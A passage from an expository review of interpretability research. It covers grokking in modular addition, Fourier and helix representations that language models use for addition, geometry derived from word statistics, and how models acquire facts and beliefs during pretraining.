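Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation relies on weight decay, although grokking sometimes happens without it. The longest delay that Power and colleagues reported came from a run without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why such cases are rare.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in common 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Softmax adds up the exponentials of the scores, usually after subtracting the highest score from each. The top answer then contributes e⁰ = 1, and an answer 16 points behind contributes about 10⁻⁷. Once the right answer leads all the others by slightly more than 16 points, the computed sum is exactly 1. The loss and the gradient for the right answer's score are then exactly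 0, and learning largely stops. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

The researchers trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and recorded how many training examples had collapsed. With enough data, the networks began to generalise, then stopped improving when the collapse began. In 64-bit arithmetic, where the right answer's logit has to lead by about 36 before an example collapses, the collapse came later and the networks generalised further. With less data, the collapse came before any improvement on unseen pairs, which looks like an ordinary failure to grok. When the researchers directly set the right answer's gradient to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

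Their main remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential of a score x with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x is at least 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x is negative

Softmax exponentiates scores, so scores of 20 and 0 become values that differ by a factor of about 485 million. Under StableMax, the factor is only 21. Without weight decay, networks trained on 40% of the pairs stayed at chance with ordinary softmax but grokked with StableMax. The StableMax networks' weight norm rose substantially as they generalised, so grokking does not require the falling weight norm seen in Nanda and colleagues' main run.

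The high scores themselves come from an easy way to reduce the loss. When every training answer is correct, a network can become more confident by enlarging its weights, without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that updates pointed largely in this direction once the network had fitted its training pairs. Their optimiser ⊥Grad removes that part:

new gradient = gradient − (the part of the gradient that points along the weights)

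With this change, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 without the usual delay, and one version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. The delay also disappeared when each number was given a random 14-digit binary code instead of a separate input, which made the pairs harder to memorise.

These experiments differ in how directly they test the role of weight decay. In plain gradient descent, a step at right angles to the weights hardly changes their norm, so ⊥Grad also keeps the norm nearly constant, much as a norm constraint would. StableMax lets the norm grow, but it changes the loss as well as repairing the arithmetic, because it rewards very high scores less. Higher precision repairs the arithmetic without changing the loss, but it only postpones the collapse.

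Nanda and colleagues' claim that grokking needs regularisation therefore applies more narrowly, to their networks trained with an ordinary softmax and limited data. In that setting, weight decay also keeps scores from growing so large that learning stops, and their run without weight decay may have failed because nothing prevented this. They had already noticed that computing the loss at lower precision rounds many gradients to zero, and used this to explain spikes in training. Prieto and colleagues' main experiments track accuracy, loss and weight norm, which do not establish that the networks form the same Fourier circuit in the same phases.

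Preventing softmax collapse explains why learning can continue, but not why it should move towards a general solution or why ungrokking should occur. Circuit efficiency explains both. The two accounts may be compatible. Both papers cite work by Lyu and Li on networks that keep training after they have fitted their data. In certain idealised networks, gradient descent without weight decay increases the lead of the right answer relative to the size of the weights, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. Softmax collapse would stop this slow improvement, while weight decay would prevent the collapse and speed up the improvement. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in the StableMax networks.

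### How frequencies compete

Neither account predicts which circuit will form. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron's weights formed waves of a single frequency, and all 11 available frequencies appeared in the layer.

The phases obey the sum rule that Swaroop found. Both inputs share a wave of phase φ here, so the output wave has phase 2φ. For a neuron that squares its input, which He and colleagues use in much of their theory, this follows from school trigonometry. Squaring cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) produces a term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), and multiplying that by the output wave gives

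½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)

The first part is largest for the right answer c and does not depend on φ. The second part differs from neuron to neuron and cancels when the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle. Squaring also leaves peaks at the wrong answers 2a and 2b, but they are half as high as the peak at the right answer, a + b.

At the start of training, every neuron contains a random mixture of all the frequencies. He et al. prove that the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

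Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, give equations that show how a small advantage becomes decisive. Let u and v be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's weights for the two inputs, and w its strength in the output weights. While the weights are small and the phases agree,

rate of change of u = C × v × w − λ × u

where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The equations for v and w have the same form. If all three strengths equal x, the rate is Cx² − λx. Take C = 1 and no weight decay, and start one frequency at 0.012 and another at 0.010. After 80 units of time they have grown to 0.30 and 0.05, so a lead of 20% has become a factor of six. With λ = 0.011, the first still grows, because it starts above λ/C, but the second shrinks towards zero. In these equations, the training loss makes the waves grow, and weight decay removes those that started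 too weak.

He and colleagues start from waves because earlier work had found them in trained networks, whereas Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the training data. When the first number in the data is 3, the answer for each second number b is b + 3, which is a shift by three places. Each other first number defines its own shift. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so different frequencies hardly affect one another early in training and compete mainly by how fast they grow. Wang and colleagues also used this method to predict frequencies for XOR, an operation that compares binary digits, and report finding them in trained networks.

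This partly answers the objection that researchers choose their progress measures after seeing the solution. They can predict from the data that a network will use waves, although the frequencies depend on its starting weights. The derivation assumes small weights and a complete table of pairs. Leaving out pairs adds random errors that average to zero.

Both theories are furthest from the original problem when they turn to grokking. He and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the complete table, where there are no unseen pairs and so no delay. Their account of grokking starts with a disturbed version of the race, in which the network memorises its training pairs, followed by two stages of generalisation in which weight decay prunes what is left over. Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs and replaced a tenth of the training labels with random ones:

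| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fitted | fitted | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | almost all fitted | almost all fitted | nearly 100% accuracy |
| 0.0005 | fitted | forgotten | generalises well |
| 0.001 | does not converge | does not converge | does not converge |

In the third row, weight decay removes memorised answers, as the cleanup phase requires. In the second, the network generalises almost perfectly while still remembering the wrong labels, so generalisation doesn't require a network to discard everything it has memorised. The first row used an ordinary softmax, so its result may again reflect numerical collapse as well as the lack of weight decay.

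### Same algorithm, different circuits

Nearly all this work uses backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, with similar optimisers. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied both the way gradients are computed and the optimiser, and they call the combination the learning rule. Some rules led only to memorisation. Every rule that produced grokking on modular addition led to the same Fourier algorithm, and the checks ruled out the Pizza algorithm. The number of neurons that took part differed between these rules.

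Their usual network had 256 neurons in its first hidden layer and learned addition modulo 31 with the Adam optimiser. About 154 of those neurons contributed to the computation, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a signal of the same size, without changing its direction, this effective number rose to 254 and accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Of the eight other optimisers they compared, only Nero, which sets the update size separately for each neuron, spread the circuit this widely.

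In the usual network, the circuit shrank during the delay before generalisation. Almost every neuron took part when the network had just fitted its training pairs, but only 59 to 67% did by the time test accuracy reached 95%. This concentration is a side effect of the optimiser rather than a cause of grokking, although a plot would make it look like a cause. The networks with equalised gradients generalised without it, and switching the rule after grokking spread out a concentrated circuit with no loss of accuracy.

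Concentrated circuits did, however, adapt to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using previously unused neurons, while distributed circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. Sager and colleagues measured how many neurons a circuit uses, which is separate from how many frequencies it uses, so their result does not show that the sharpening of the Fourier spectrum is also a side effect.

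### Which parts of the three-phase account hold up

The best-tested claims are about what determines whether a network ends up with a memorising or a generalising solution. With an ordinary softmax and limited data, changing the weight decay changes when a network generalises and whether it does so during the run. Ungrokking shows that the amount of data can determine which solution lasts, even after the generalising circuit has formed.

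The evidence that weight decay causes the circuit to form is much weaker. Nanda and colleagues inferred this mainly from a falling weight norm, but Prieto and colleagues' networks generalised without one. In Wang and colleagues' equations, the loss drives the growth of the waves and weight decay only filters them. Weight decay does cause cleanup in some runs, but test accuracy can also rise while the memorised part remains, if the circuit's contribution outgrows it.

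The memorisation phase comes first only if the training set is small enough and its inputs are distinct enough. The timing of the phases, the fall in weight norm and the number of neurons involved all vary with the training set-up.

No one has yet tested the two later phases separately in modular addition. Researchers could copy Nanda and colleagues' network at epoch 9,400, just before cleanup, and continue training one copy with weight decay and one without, using a loss that does not collapse. If test loss fell at the same time in both copies, something other than weight decay would be ending the delay. Lin and Wang came closest to this experiment when they temporarily changed weight decay on their parity task.

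## Fourier features and delayed generalisation in language models

Circular representations suit modular addition because its answers wrap around. Ordinary addition does not wrap around, and language models learn it during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, most of which is used only once. Researchers have nevertheless found wave-like patterns, called Fourier features, in how language models represent numbers, and some also report grokking during pretraining. There is good evidence that the models use these features to add. It is less clear why the features formed, and whether a delay in pretraining is the same kind of event as the delay in grokked modular addition.

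### Rough size and last digit in GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It then answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly.

The main plots show how much each layer raises the score of each possible answer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while most MLP layers favoured numbers close to the correct answer, 108. Fourier analysis of these scores showed strong components that repeat about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers. The MLP layers also had strong components with much longer periods.

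Slow waves indicate the answer's rough size, while fast waves help separate it from its neighbours. A wave with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.007% lower at 107, so it barely distinguishes the two. A wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 108 is 19% lower at 107, but it peaks again at 98 and 118. If the slow waves place the answer within four of 108 and the fast ones show that it ends in 8, the answer must be 108.

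Zhou and colleagues filtered these waves out of the layers' outputs to test whether the model depends on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers filtered | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The errors were also the kinds expected. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. The MLP layers must also supply some information about the last digit, because removing fast waves from both kinds of layer hurt performance far more than removing them from attention alone.

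Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random starting weights, and it reached only 94.4% accuracy. It showed no fast waves and was often off by one. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached 54.0% from random weights. When the researchers gave it token embeddings from a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

Pretraining on text therefore helps a model learn addition. The fast waves in the pretrained embeddings are a plausible reason, but the embeddings also contain other information about numbers. Removing only these waves before training on addition would show whether they are responsible.

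For larger models, some of the evidence comes from their mistakes in addition. When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave a wrong answer, it was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this was true of every wrong answer. A model that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size of the sum would make these errors. But a model that adds digit by digit and forgets to carry would make them too, so the errors alone don't show that these models use Fourier features.

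### Number helices in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time.

After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for numbers also contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Their largest principal component rose almost linearly as the numbers went from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore described each number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a helix, the shape made by combining a line with a circle. The line matters for larger answers because numbers 100 apart, such as 8 and 108, are in the same place on every circle.

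They tested the helix with activation patching, which works as follows for the sum 36 + 59:

1. Give the model a different sum, such as 20 + 59.
2. Replace its vector for 20 with the vector that the helix predicts for 36.
3. Measure how much the score of 95 rises.

In GPT-J, the real vector for the first number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 on average, at the layer where it had the most effect. The helix raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13 and a polynomial curve by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order did not work, so the helix's result doesn't just reflect a flexible formula. The helix keeps most of what GPT-J uses for addition but misses information used in other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16 and the principal components raised it by 6.65.

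Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation in GPT-J. Attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. They conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in their small transformer.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. In small networks, this step distinguishes the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, and both end with waves in a + b. The helix for the sum also accounted for less of the model's behaviour in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model combines.

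### Separate rules in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as two Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that each model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. The heuristics are many simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely.

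The researchers plotted the activity of individual neurons as heatmaps, as Nanda and colleagues had done. In Llama3-8B, one neuron was active in subtraction problems whose answer lay between 150 and 180. Other neurons responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic, and they could assign 91% of these neurons to rules of this kind.

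Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off as many neurons from rules that didn't apply.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, also splits addition into parts. In 2025, researchers traced how it adds 36 and 59. One route gives an approximate total of about 92, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to give the sum's last digit, 5. Together they give 95. The researchers identified these routes in a simplified replacement for the model's MLPs, using heatmaps like those of Nikankin and colleagues, and then tested them in the model itself.

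Suppressing the component for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The two routes can therefore be disturbed separately, although the exact result is hard to predict.

The model also uses the component that combines 6 and 9 when a text requires that addition without presenting it as an arithmetic problem. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The volumes count up from 1959, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

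### One algorithm or several routes

A difference between models cannot explain the disagreement between Kantamneni and Tegmark and Nikankin and colleagues, since both pairs of results include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of it comes from describing similar neurons in different ways. Take a hypothetical neuron that receives this input for the sum a + b:

cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10)

Suppose the neuron becomes active only when its input is above 1.9. The input is 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and it falls to 1.81 or less if either digit changes by one. On a heatmap, the neuron would look like one entry in a table of last digits, while a Fourier analysis of its input would show two waves, and both descriptions would be correct. Switching the neuron off would mainly harm sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9, so an ablation wouldn't distinguish between the two descriptions.

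Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted formulas of this type to neurons in GPT-J, with straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. With about 1% of the neurons, the model could still answer 80% of the sums it normally gets right. Replacing those neurons' inputs with the fitted formulas kept roughly three quarters of that performance. In Nanda and colleagues' grokked network, by contrast, deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss. Waves describe a large part of addition in GPT-J, but leave out much more than in the small network.

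The two accounts imply different causes of mistakes. A model that learned many separate rules should fail where it has too few of them, while a model that uses one general method should fail because of noise or weak signals. Nikankin and colleagues looked for missing rules in Llama3-8B and found that problems the model got wrong had more applicable rule neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. This counts against missing rules as the cause, but weak support could occur under either account.

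The best-supported description lies between the two. GPT-2-XL and Claude 3.5 Haiku both combine a rough estimate with information about the last digit, and a model can compute each part using Fourier features. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that models use these features, but regard them as one part of a larger mechanism.

### Circles from word statistics

A strong wave in a language model's number embeddings is weaker evidence of an algorithm than one in a grokked network. Anything that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so its Fourier components can only have periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Even if a model gave each last digit an arbitrary code, the spectrum would have peaks at these periods. Zhou and colleagues found peaks in the embeddings at 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. These show that the last digit matters, but not that the model adds by rotating around a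 circle. The inputs to addition modulo 113 have no such repeating pattern, so a few strong frequencies are more surprising there.

Circles can form without calculation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them, so January and March appear together about as often as June and August. The paper proves that this symmetry produces circles in word embedding models, which give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.

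The calculation is simple for a model that tries to make the dot product of two months' vectors equal to their association in text. Call the association f(d) for months that are d months apart. The strength of the wave that completes k cycles per year is then

strength of wave k = sum of f(d) × cos(2πkd/12) over all twelve values of d

Suppose the association is 3 for a month with itself and falls by 1 with each month of distance, down to −3 for months six months apart. The wave that completes one cycle per year accounts for 83% of the variance in the vectors. Its cosine and sine trace a circle, so a two-dimensional plot of the vectors shows the months arranged like hours on a clock. This circle appears even though training never required the model to work out which month comes five months after October.

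Karkada and colleagues report that their predictions match both large language models and simpler embedding models. The geometry largely remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They explain this with a hidden variable that influences the frequencies of many words. For months, this variable could be the time of year, since words such as "snow" also appear more often near some months than others.

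*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result beyond circles. It proves that if the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words stay the same under a group of transformations, as those of the months do when every month moves forward by one, then the words' embeddings consist of entries from the group's representations. The theory also accounts for a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in large language models. Chughtai and colleagues believed their networks used the same kind of representations to combine permutations. But because co-occurrence statistics can produce a group's representations in an embedding, finding them there doesn't show that the model can combine the group's elements.

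A circle in a text model's embedding therefore doesn't show that the model can do arithmetic, that it uses the circle for anything, or that the circle formed because it was useful for arithmetic. Activation patching and filtering show that trained models do use periodic number representations to add, but they don't show why those representations formed.

Text statistics might give numbers a periodic arrangement before the model learns to use it for addition, which would be the reverse of the order a training plot suggests. The experiment with frozen embeddings fits this order, because GPT-2-small learned to add much better when it started with number embeddings from pretraining. Decimal notation and the frequent use of round numbers make it plausible that text statistics produce the periods of 2, 5 and 10, but this is a separate question from the one about months.

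### Following addition through pretraining

A Fourier measure should be easier to choose in advance for a language model than for a grokking run, because decimal notation suggests periods such as 2, 5 and 10 before training begins. But the strength of these periods in the embeddings could rise because of word statistics alone. Zhou and colleagues filtered components with these periods out of the layers of a trained model. Doing the same at every checkpoint, and recording how much worse the model becomes at addition, would give a more useful measure.

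Of the four studies of addition, only Nikankin and colleagues followed a model through pretraining. They examined Pythia-6.9B at 13 checkpoints between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and tracked neurons that matched their rules, not Fourier components. The neurons that made up the final set of rules appeared gradually. On average across the checkpoints, neurons that kept their role until the end supplied 79% of the rules' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

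Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the mechanism emerges steadily instead of appearing abruptly or replacing an earlier one. Their ablations support this for the period they examined, because they show what the model relied on at each checkpoint and not just which neurons were present. However, they started at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. The model had already acquired much of the skill by then, so the results are better evidence of how it refined its arithmetic than of how it first learned to add. An abrupt change or a different early mechanism could have occurred in the first 16% of training.

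### What "delayed" means when a text is read once

The delay is easier to define in a grokking run, where the training set is fixed, than in pretraining, where new text keeps arriving. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on each pair in its training set about 10,000 times before it generalised to the other pairs.

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) argues that the ability to copy from context develops through "a special grokking". But if a model is reading fresh text, it cannot show the gap between training and test performance usually seen in grokking, because its loss on each new batch already measures performance on unseen examples. Copying may improve long after the average loss has begun to flatten, which makes it late compared with other skills but doesn't mean that the model first memorised examples of copying and then generalised from them.

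Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to continue repeated sequences. It showed a gap between training and test loss only when it was trained repeatedly on the same sequences. By this standard, copying in pretraining resembles the phase change that Olsson and colleagues described more than it resembles grokking. The paper on copying did not test broader forms of in-context learning, because its researchers lacked the computing power to train models that were good enough at them.

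*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports a result closer to the original meaning of grokking, that generalisation can emerge well after memorisation in OLMoE, the 7-billion-parameter model in which Xu tracked attention sinks. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many expert networks in each layer, so each text takes a particular route through the model. According to the paper, these routes became more similar and more consistent as the model moved from memorising to generalising. The paper proposes two measures of this change that track generalisation without a separate test set.

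A low loss on a training text does not by itself show that the model has memorised it, because general knowledge of language also lowers the loss. The test for memorisation needs a comparison with similar text the model has not seen. If the model predicts the training text much better, it has retained something specific to that text. The date of memorisation would then depend on how large a difference is required, and the date of generalisation would depend on which test questions are treated as related to the text.

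A language model keeps training on new text during the delay, which creates a larger problem. If a model memorises some algebra problems early in pretraining and solves new ones only much later, it may have trained on many explanations of algebra in between. The improvement could then be ordinary learning from new data and have little to do with the problems it memorised.

Researchers could test whether delayed generalisation in a language model is grokking by copying a checkpoint soon after memorisation, then training one copy only on text already used in training and another on new text. If the first copy learned to solve new problems after a delay, this would be grokking in the original sense. If only the second improved, the delay would mostly reflect text the model had not yet been trained on. Grokking is more plausible for passages that occur many times in the training data, since the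 small experiments also repeated their training examples.

If routes become more consistent as performance improves, the routing measures may be useful for monitoring, but the consistency could be a side effect of learning, like the shrinking circuits that Sager and colleagues found in modular addition. Changing how the model routes tokens during training, while keeping the data the same, would be a better test of whether routing contributes to the improvement.

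### Grokking in an image model

Small arithmetic networks and language models differ in architecture, data and task. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) kept modular addition but used a diffusion model, which produces an image by starting with random noise and removing it, usually in many steps. Their model receives pictures of two letters and has to draw a third. The letters A to W stand for 0 to 22, so F and T (5 and 19) should produce B, because 24 is 1 modulo 23.

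When each letter always had the same picture, a one-layer model fitted its training pairs early and generalised much later. Its attention layer used four frequencies. At the input to the MLP, the waves for the two numbers had combined into the products that the trigonometric identities require. For the cosine identity at frequency 1, the two coefficients were 138,910 and −139,849, which differ in size by less than 1%. The identities explained 87 to 96% of the variance along the directions the researchers examined.

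These products already exist before the MLP's nonlinear step, so attention must do the multiplication. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the MLP had to supply the products for three of the five frequencies. The evidence from the diffusion model is somewhat less direct, because Kim and colleagues estimated the relevant directions by giving the model the correct picture and recording its activity, whereas Nanda and colleagues read them from the output weights. Even so, the agreement between the two models suggests that grokking and the trigonometric solution do not depend on words or symbols as output. It is weak evidence about language models, because the diffusion model also learned from a small, fixed table of sums.

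When the number of different pictures per letter rose to 256, the original one-layer design no longer grokked, and making it wider didn't help. With another MLP before the attention layer, the model grouped pictures of the same letter together and reached 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. The model had to recognise the symbols before it could add them, a step that ordinary modular addition experiments skip by giving every number its own token.

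Kim and colleagues then tested when the model's answer becomes fixed during drawing. Partway through the 50 steps, they replaced the unfinished picture with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model often still drew the right letter if they did this early, but never if they did it from about step 20 onwards. Across different moduli and two sets of characters, the point at which correction failed closely tracked the point at which the waves in the MLP input became less concentrated, with an R² of 0.84.

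The researchers interpret this as a switch from arithmetic to visual refinement. The timing is consistent with this, but the intervention changed the picture, not the waves. As the noise decreases, the wrong letter also becomes easier to see, which could both make the model follow it and weaken the waves. Removing the waves early in the drawing process, without changing the picture, would test more directly whether the model needs them to correct its answer.

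## Whether such plots can trace a belief in a frontier model

Copying and modular addition are narrow skills, but people often want to know what is believed by frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. A belief here means a proposition that a model treats as true across varied questions and uses. A model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" shows one sign of such a belief. It shows more signs if it also relies on the fact when planning a trip and corrects a text that says the capital is Lyon.

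### How a belief differs from the two skills

| | Modular addition | Induction | A belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer for every input | yes, for all 12,769 pairs | yes, on repeated random tokens | no, the relevant questions are open-ended |
| Known algorithm | adding angles | finding an earlier match and copying what followed | only an outline |
| One circuit | a few frequencies in one layer | a previous-token head and an induction head | probably many parts |
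| Visible in the loss | sharp drop on unseen pairs | bump in training loss | far too small |

Without a full set of right answers, researchers have to choose the questions themselves and judge whether a free-form answer expresses the belief.

Research on factual recall has produced an outline of an algorithm. Early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, MLPs retrieve stored facts about it, and later attention selects the fact needed to answer the question. This describes how a model finds a fact, but not how it resolves a conflict between texts or uses the fact in reasoning. Researchers still disagree about the algorithm language models use even for addition, where every answer is exact.

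The parts of a model that recall a fact also change during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked factual recall in OLMo-7B and suggests that some attention heads take on new roles while the MLPs stay more stable. As with induction heads, a list of these parts made from the finished model could therefore be wrong for earlier checkpoints.

The loss curve can't help trace a belief in a frontier model, because learning one fact changes the average loss far less than chance does. If one in ten million tokens depends on the fact, and the loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats, the average loss falls by 0.0000003 nats. If losses on single tokens vary by about 3 nats, chance alone moves an average over 10,000 tokens by about 0.03 nats, which is 100,000 times as much.

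### What a plot about paracetamol would need

Take the belief that paracetamol is safe. This is too vague to plot, because the drug is safe for most adults at the recommended dose but can destroy the liver in an overdose. To trace the belief, a researcher would have to:

1. Fix one proposition, such as "the recommended dose of paracetamol is safe for a healthy adult".
2. Write questions that depend on it, some of them indirectly. One might ask for the contents of a first-aid kit, and another might use the drug's American name, acetaminophen.
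3. Put the questions in a form that every checkpoint can handle. Early checkpoints can't follow instructions, so the researcher would compare the probabilities of "safe" and "dangerous" at the end of a sentence.
4. Do the same for invented drugs, to find out what the model would say about any medicine.
5. Argue against the proposition and see whether the answers change.
6. Find an internal quantity that rises and falls with the answers, then alter it and see whether the answers follow.
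7. Train again without the texts that support the proposition, or stop the tokens that state it from counting towards the loss, as HAPAX did with copying.

The comparison with invented drugs matters because texts call most medicines safe. Suppose a checkpoint prefers "safe" to "dangerous" by 80% to 20% for paracetamol, and by 70% to 30% for invented names. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.85. Only the difference, 0.54, reflects what the model has learned about paracetamol in particular.

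The model's responses to the questions and counterarguments would produce a plot of its behaviour. Altering the internal quantity would test whether the model uses it, and retraining would test which texts produced the belief. Only a new training run could show whether the internal quantity gives advance warning.

### Learning facts about invented people

The best causal evidence about how models start to learn facts comes from much simpler material. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model on sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not answer by repeating a memorised sentence.

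They compared the loss on the attributes with the lowest possible loss for a model that knows nothing about individuals. With 200 equally common birthplaces, for instance, that baseline would be the natural logarithm of 200, or 5.3 nats. The loss fell quickly to the baseline and stayed there, then fell again as the model learned facts about individuals. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

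Zucchet and colleagues suspected that attention was developing during the plateau. To test this, they saved checkpoints of one model, then trained new models that had to use the attention patterns of a chosen checkpoint. The new models learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and had no plateau with patterns from after it. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the first model was then attending to the words that indicate the attribute type and neglecting the name.

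This experiment changes training, so it is evidence that forming the attention patterns, as a whole, helped produce the new ability. The evidence for the particular circuit is weaker because it comes from a plot showing that attention to names rises during the plateau. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports a similar order when trained models continue training on new facts. The mix of specialised heads in these models changes until a turning point and then settles.

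However, the model uses the same attention circuit for every person in the dataset, so a plot of the circuit's development can show when the model becomes able to store facts about individuals, but not when it learned where a particular person was born.

As the model learned about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never encountered. Growing confidence is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a particular fact, so the paracetamol plot would need the comparison with invented drugs at every checkpoint. Zucchet and colleagues also argue that the final model does not retain the data it saw before the plateau ended. If the same holds for ordinary text, many early documents about paracetamol had no lasting effect on what a frontier model believes about it.

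### One fact gained and partly lost

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked single facts in much larger models. They resumed pretraining OLMo checkpoints with 1 and 7 billion parameters and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training data. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, either word for word or in paraphrase. At every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to key phrases in the original sentence, in a paraphrase of it, and in a new statement that combined several sentences.

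The probability rose soon after each exposure and then declined. The decline followed a simple formula, where t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of steps since the peak that followed the last exposure:

share of the gain lost between t₁ and t₂ = a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for original sentences repeated word for word and 0.15 for combined statements learned from paraphrases. Each exposure improved the model least on combined statements, but the model usually forgot them more slowly.

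The outcome depends on how often a fact comes up. Suppose each exposure adds 0.3 nats to the log probability of a phrase and the model loses 0.2 before the next one. After 11 exposures, the phrase is about three times as probable as at the start. If the exposures are so far apart that the model loses the full 0.3 each time, it never makes lasting progress. Chang and colleagues propose that this is why models fail to learn rare facts.

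Because the researchers chose when the model would read each passage, their results are good evidence that the exposures produced the gains. They did not look for an internal structure, so the experiment does not show whether one exists or whether the model uses it. The formula could be used to make forecasts from how often a fact appears, but they have not tested it that way. A higher probability for a phrase is also much less than a belief, since a model can learn a claim's wording while treating the claim as fiction.

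The gradual gains that Chang and colleagues found are compatible with the sudden change that Zucchet and colleagues found. A recall circuit shared by all facts may form abruptly, and the model may then learn individual facts a little at a time. It would probably learn a belief about a widely discussed drug this way, over thousands of documents. If so, there is no single moment when the model acquires the belief, and a plot can't show one.

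### Matching features across checkpoints

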